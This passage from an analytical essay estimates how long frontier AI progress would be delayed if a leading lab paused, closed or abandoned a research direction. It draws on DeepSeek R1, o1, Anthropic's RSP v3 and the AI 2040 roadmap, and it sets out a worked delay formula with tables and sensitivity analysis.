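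The training makes answers that do better than the model's other attempts more likely, and worse ones less likely. DeepSeek first used it to make a small model better at mathematics. The main step to R1 was applying the same kind of training to a far larger model and letting it reason at much greater length.

When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it gave competitors evidence that reinforcement learning was worth pursuing. It announced that it had used this method to train the model, and that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time for the model to think. Competitors had learned roughly the same thing from the scaling laws in 2020, which showed that results improved predictably with more compute.

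R1 was therefore independent in some respects and not in others:

| Part of R1 | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Idea that longer reasoning helps | Earlier research by several groups |
| Evidence that it works on a large scale | o1 |
| Training method | DeepSeek, before o1 |
| Base model | DeepSeek, with some text by OpenAI's models in the web data |

Without o1, DeepSeek would have had the method and the model but less reason to commit its scarce chips to them. It was already applying reinforcement learning to mathematics, so a delay of several months to a year seems more plausible than one of several years. Release dates can't show how long the delay would have been, because every competitor's release came after OpenAI's announcement.

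DeepMind trailed GPT-3 by about 14 months, but the first rival reasoning models appeared only ten weeks after OpenAI's. Part of the difference is that developers could train reasoning into a language model they already had, whereas DeepMind had to train Gopher from scratch. Unlike in 2020, the labs also all had teams and chips for large language models, and they took new results from OpenAI seriously.

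### New directions in late 2026

When a company pursues a direction that others reject, its withdrawal can cause two delays, one while another developer decides to make the same bet and one while it builds the model. When every lab already knows what to build, only the second delay remains, and rivals have usually done part of the work. Measurements of how soon competitors match a released model capture only the second delay, because the release has already ended the first.

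The delay can be long even when other developers know which direction to take. After GPT-3, the next step was fairly obvious, yet other companies needed almost a year after GPT-4's release to match it. OpenAI had started earlier and had more practice.

The leading labs of late 2026 are mostly competing with a known approach, training larger models with more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI and Anthropic have matched each other's advances within weeks or months. In 2020, belief in scale was concentrated in one modestly sized company, so losing that company would have removed most of the people prepared to act on it. By 2026, every large developer and its investors held that belief.

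Unfashionable ideas also have more possible backers than they did in 2020. The 29 new labs that raised $23 billion in two years raised almost $800 million each on average. That is about 16 times the $49 million Cottier estimates OpenAI spent on compute to develop GPT-3, including failed attempts. A few labs have most of the money, but dozens of groups could now probably afford to spend $49 million on an unfashionable idea.

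Only a handful of companies can afford to test an idea that pays off only at the scale of the newest models. If the one company that believed in such an idea withdrew, the others might not try it for years. Outsiders would have trouble recognising this loss. OpenAI was already working on GPT-3 in December 2019, but if it had closed then, outsiders judging it by its published models would have had reason to think it was easy to replace, since Google's T5 had seven times as many parameters as GPT-2.

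## A worked estimate under different assumptions

Few people have published estimates of how much one company advances frontier AI, and they measured different things. Some estimated how long a leading company could pause before a rival overtook it. Others guessed how much a company's existence has sped up the whole industry.

### Published guesses

In an online exchange in 2023, a critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer over nine months. The critic's main reason was a belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because it had a serious competitor. Taken literally, the guess means that nine months of progress would have taken 12 to 14 months without Anthropic, so progress would have been 25% to 36% slower. That is much larger than the 16% slowdown in Gan's model when one of three labs almost stops.

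A defender of careful AI companies replied that releasing a product early doesn't bring later AI forward by the same amount. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for a few months, research would have continued, and the companies already in the field had enough money to work at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. ChatGPT also alerted politicians sooner, which could lead to earlier regulation. The critic expected the gain to compound because better AI speeds up AI research and attracts investment. The defender saw no reason for a three-month gain to grow, since another launch would eventually have attracted the investors. Neither had data on what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic.

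Anthropic has since made the size of its lead part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. If it has a lead, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until the lead is gone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, says the old policy had always let Anthropic drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

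A company that follows this rule resumes before anyone passes it, so its pause can last no longer than it takes the closest rival to catch up.

AI 2040, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, comes with a roadmap for a cautious company that leads the field without much government help. According to a summary, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the roadmap assumes that American or foreign competitors would overtake such a company within one to 12 months. This range is a planning assumption in a self-described very rough draft. The company would spend most of that time on a pause for safety work and keep the rest in reserve. The roadmap also covers the option of pausing and being overtaken, but predicts that chief executives would strongly resist it.

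The AI Futures Project thinks a pause by the whole United States alone could delay frontier AI by "at most a year or so", while an international agreement could delay it by years and potentially decades. The estimates differ because rivals keep working in the first case and stop in the second.

### Adding up the effects

The time until a rival overtakes the leader is only one part of the delay. For a capability that the leader would have reached a year after it withdrew, a simple estimate is:

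delay = *S* + *P* + *E* − *G*

All four terms are in months. *S* is the standstill, the time the closest rival needs to catch up with the leader. *P* is the extra time the rival then needs to make the next year's worth of progress because it can no longer learn from the leader. *E* is the time lost because rivals slow down, and it is negative if they speed up. *G* is the time rivals save by using the leader's former staff and chips.

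If the lab resumes work at its old speed, the length of its pause caps the delay, whatever the four terms add up to.

A returning lab can also make up some of the lost time. Gan simulates a leader that pauses for 36 months while a follower six months behind keeps working. The follower overtakes the leader. But the leader does research much faster and by then has far more chips, so it still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. Without the pause it would have got there in month 18, so the pause delays it by less than 22 months.

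Each input to the estimate is measured (taken from records such as dated releases and test scores), modelled (calculated from equations) or assumed (guessed). Gan labels his inputs in a similar way. The results here are illustrations, not forecasts.

### A near-level lab pauses

Suppose that one of several labs at about the same level pauses for at least a year and a half and keeps its staff and chips. These are the inputs:

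| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lead | 5 days | 52 days | 103 days | Measured |
| Share of the rival's progress that comes from the paused lab | 0% | 10% | 20% | Assumed |
| *E*, months lost because rivals ease off | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | Low and high modelled, middle assumed |
| *G*, months saved by hiring the lab's staff | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | Assumed |

The raw leads come from Epoch's September scores. The average delay is five days without Anthropic's models and 52 days without OpenAI's. The median wait for another company to match an OpenAI record is 103 days.

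The high value of *E* is the two-month shift in Gan's model when one of three labs almost stops, scaled down from an 18-month period to a year. The low value assumes that rivals raise the research share of their compute from 50% to 60%, which makes them about 10% faster under the square-root rule. The middle value is about a third of the high one, because companies seem to take about a year to change their spending.

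The values of *G* are based on the assumption that about 6% of the lab's staff join its largest competitors during the year. If they all went to one rival the same size as the lab, that rival would be working about 3% faster by the end of the year. Because they would arrive gradually, the rival would save only about 0.2 months.

If *q* is the share of the rival's progress that comes from the paused lab, then *u* = *q*/(1 − *q*). The standstill is the raw lead multiplied by (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, as in the catch-up formula, and *P* is 12*u*. With the middle values, the sum is:

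*u* = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111

*S* = 1.7 × 1.054 = 1.8 months

*P* = 12 × 0.111 = 1.3 months

delay = 1.8 + 1.3 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 3.5 months

With the high values, *u* is 0.25:

*S* = 3.4 × 1.116 = 3.8 months

*P* = 12 × 0.25 = 3.0 months

delay = 3.8 + 3.0 + 1.4 − 0 = 8.2 months

With the low values, the rival learns nothing from the paused lab and has almost no gap to close:

delay = 0.2 + 0 − 1.0 − 0.2 = −1.0 months

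A negative delay means the frontier reaches the level sooner than it would have without the pause. That could happen if rivals saw an opportunity and moved more of their chips into research.

### Closure, a longer lead and an abandoned direction

If the same lab closes, the measured leads and assumed shares stay the same, but its products disappear. Assuming rivals have stored nothing they can still copy, the standstill is therefore the raw lead multiplied by 1 + *u*.

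The larger change is in *G*. In the middle case, a rival gets a third more compute, becomes about 15% faster under the square-root rule and saves 1.6 months over a year's worth of progress. In the low case, it also gets a third more researchers, becomes 33% faster and saves 3.0 months. In the high case, it gets only a share of the chips proportional to its size, becomes 4% faster and saves half a month. These savings are modelled, but how much of the lab a rival would obtain is assumed.

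A leader that is six months ahead when it halts is a different matter, because its rival may depend on it heavily. A six-month lead is within the AI Futures Project's range for the American lead over China, but here it is an assumption. The standstills are Gan's modelled catch-up times:

- 4.4 months if the follower has as much compute as the leader
- 7.6 months if its own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed
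- 12 months if it runs at 13%

The leader keeps its staff, so *E* and *G* are the same as for the near-level lab that pauses.

With such a dependent follower, constant research speeds would give delays of several years, so *P* has to allow for growing compute. If research capacity doubles every year, the work a lab does between two dates is proportional to 2^(end/12) − 2^(start/12), with the dates in months. The leader would have done 2 − 1 = 1 unit in the year after it halted. A follower that draws level in month *C* and works at a fraction *a* of the leader's speed finishes the same work in month *T*, where:

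*a* × (2^(*T*/12) − 2^(*C*/12)) = 1

With *a* at 0.42 and *C* at 7.6, *T* is 23.7 months. The level is 11.7 months late, with 7.6 months due to the standstill and 4.1 to slower progress. For the follower with equal compute, *P* is negative. That follower starts the leader's next year of work 4.4 months late, but has more chips for it than the leader would have had.

In the last case, a firm drops a direction nobody else is pursuing, as OpenAI might have done with very large language models in 2019. This delays that direction, but progress elsewhere may continue. Suppose someone would otherwise have succeeded after 12 months on average, and the firm provides a share *s* of the chance of success each month. In a memoryless race, the firm's withdrawal multiplies the average time to success by 1/(1 − *s*), so the average delay is 12 × *s*/(1 − *s*) months.

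The low value, six months, corresponds to an *s* of one third and matches Cottier's central estimate for the scaling laws and GPT-3. The middle value, 18 months, requires an *s* of 0.6. It is halfway between one and two years, the likelier range for a world in which OpenAI had never pursued scale. The high value requires an *s* of 0.75, meaning that the firm provides three quarters of the chance. All three shares are assumptions. *s* can't be 1, even if nobody else is working on the idea now, because someone would probably take it up later.

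| Case | Value | *S* | *P* | *E* | *G* | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-level lab pauses | Low | 0.2 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| | Middle | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| | High | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Near-level lab closes | Low | 0.2 | 0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −3.8 |
| | Middle | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| | High | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| Leader six months ahead halts | Low | 4.4 | −2.1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
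| | Middle | 7.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 12.1 |
| | High | 12.0 | 15.2 | 1.4 | 0 | 28.6 |
| Firm drops a unique direction | Low | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| | Middle | – | – | – | – | 18 |
| | High | – | – | – | – | 36 |

The decimals let readers check the sums. Each low or high delay is calculated with every input at its extreme in the same direction. That combination is unlikely, so the realistic ranges are narrower if these inputs are about right.

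With the middle values, a closure delays the frontier 1.4 months less than a pause does, because a rival can rent the closed lab's chips. This difference depends on when the chips become useful. If they helped with only half of the next year's progress, the middle estimate for a closure would rise from 2.1 to 2.9 months.

The high estimate for the leader with a six-month lead applies to a follower that gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader, which doesn't fit OpenAI or Anthropic. If a close competitor got a fifth of its progress from the leader, *S* and *P* would total 8.3 months, compared with 27.2 in the high estimate. The delay also depends heavily on the length of the lead. The same competitor would be only about four months late if it had started seven weeks behind.

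### Which inputs matter most

For the near-level lab that pauses, changing one input at a time and leaving the rest at their middle values gives these results:

| Input changed | Delay with its low value | Delay with its high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lead | 1.9 months | 5.3 months | 3.4 months |
| Share of progress from the paused lab | 2.1 months | 5.3 months | 3.2 months |
| Rivals' effort | 2.0 months | 4.4 months | 2.4 months |
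| Staff who move to rivals | 3.4 months | 3.6 months | 0.2 months |

The raw lead affects the delay most. A lead of four and a half months, about what a shaky comparison of scores suggested for Anthropic in November 2026, would raise the delay to about six and a half months. The rival's dependence on the paused lab, which nobody has measured, matters almost as much. It matters more than the lead for a capability due two years after the withdrawal instead of one. In that case, varying the dependence from 0% to 20% changes the delay by 6.2 months, while varying the lead changes it by 3.4 months.

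The estimates for the near-level lab also overstate the delay because they assume constant speeds. If research capacity doubles every year, as in the six-month-lead case, the middle estimate for the pause falls from 3.5 months to 3.1, and the high estimate falls from 8.2 to 7.0.

If the developer closes, who gets its chips and researchers matters almost as much. With the other inputs unchanged, the delay is 0.7 months if one rival gets a third more of both, and 3.2 months if that rival gets only its proportional share of the chips. A government or landlord that decided who could rent the data centres could therefore change the delay considerably.

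When the leader is six months ahead, the strength of the follower's own research affects the delay far more than any other factor. The delay is almost 25 months longer if the follower has 13% of the leader's research speed than if it has equal compute, even with *E* and *G* unchanged. When a firm drops a unique direction, the delay depends on *s*. Raising *s* from 0.75 to 0.9 would triple the delay from three years to nine. The formula is therefore of little use for forecasting when one firm does almost all the work.

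### Effects the sum may count twice

*P* and *E* can overlap, because a rival that releases something similar soon after the leader may have learned from the leader's product or hurried to match it. Google's first reasoning model, for example, came out three months after o1. Using that episode to estimate both how much Google learned from OpenAI and how much competition from OpenAI sped it up would count some of the same months twice.

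Former employees who join a rival add to its workforce, which *G* includes, but they also bring knowledge that *P* counts as lost. After a closure, *P* should therefore be somewhat smaller than the table suggests, unless the staff scatter to new companies or leave the field.

Chips are also easy to count twice. A rival that rents the departed lab's data centres may cancel some of its own orders and so gain less than the full amount. The low estimate for a closure also counts some capacity twice. It assumes that the rival moves chips from customers to research and puts all of the departed lab's chips into research too, although many of that lab's customers would need a new supplier. If the rival had to serve them with the extra third of its compute, it would gain only the researchers. It would then be about 15% faster instead of 33%, and the frontier would arrive about two and a half months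 early instead of almost four.
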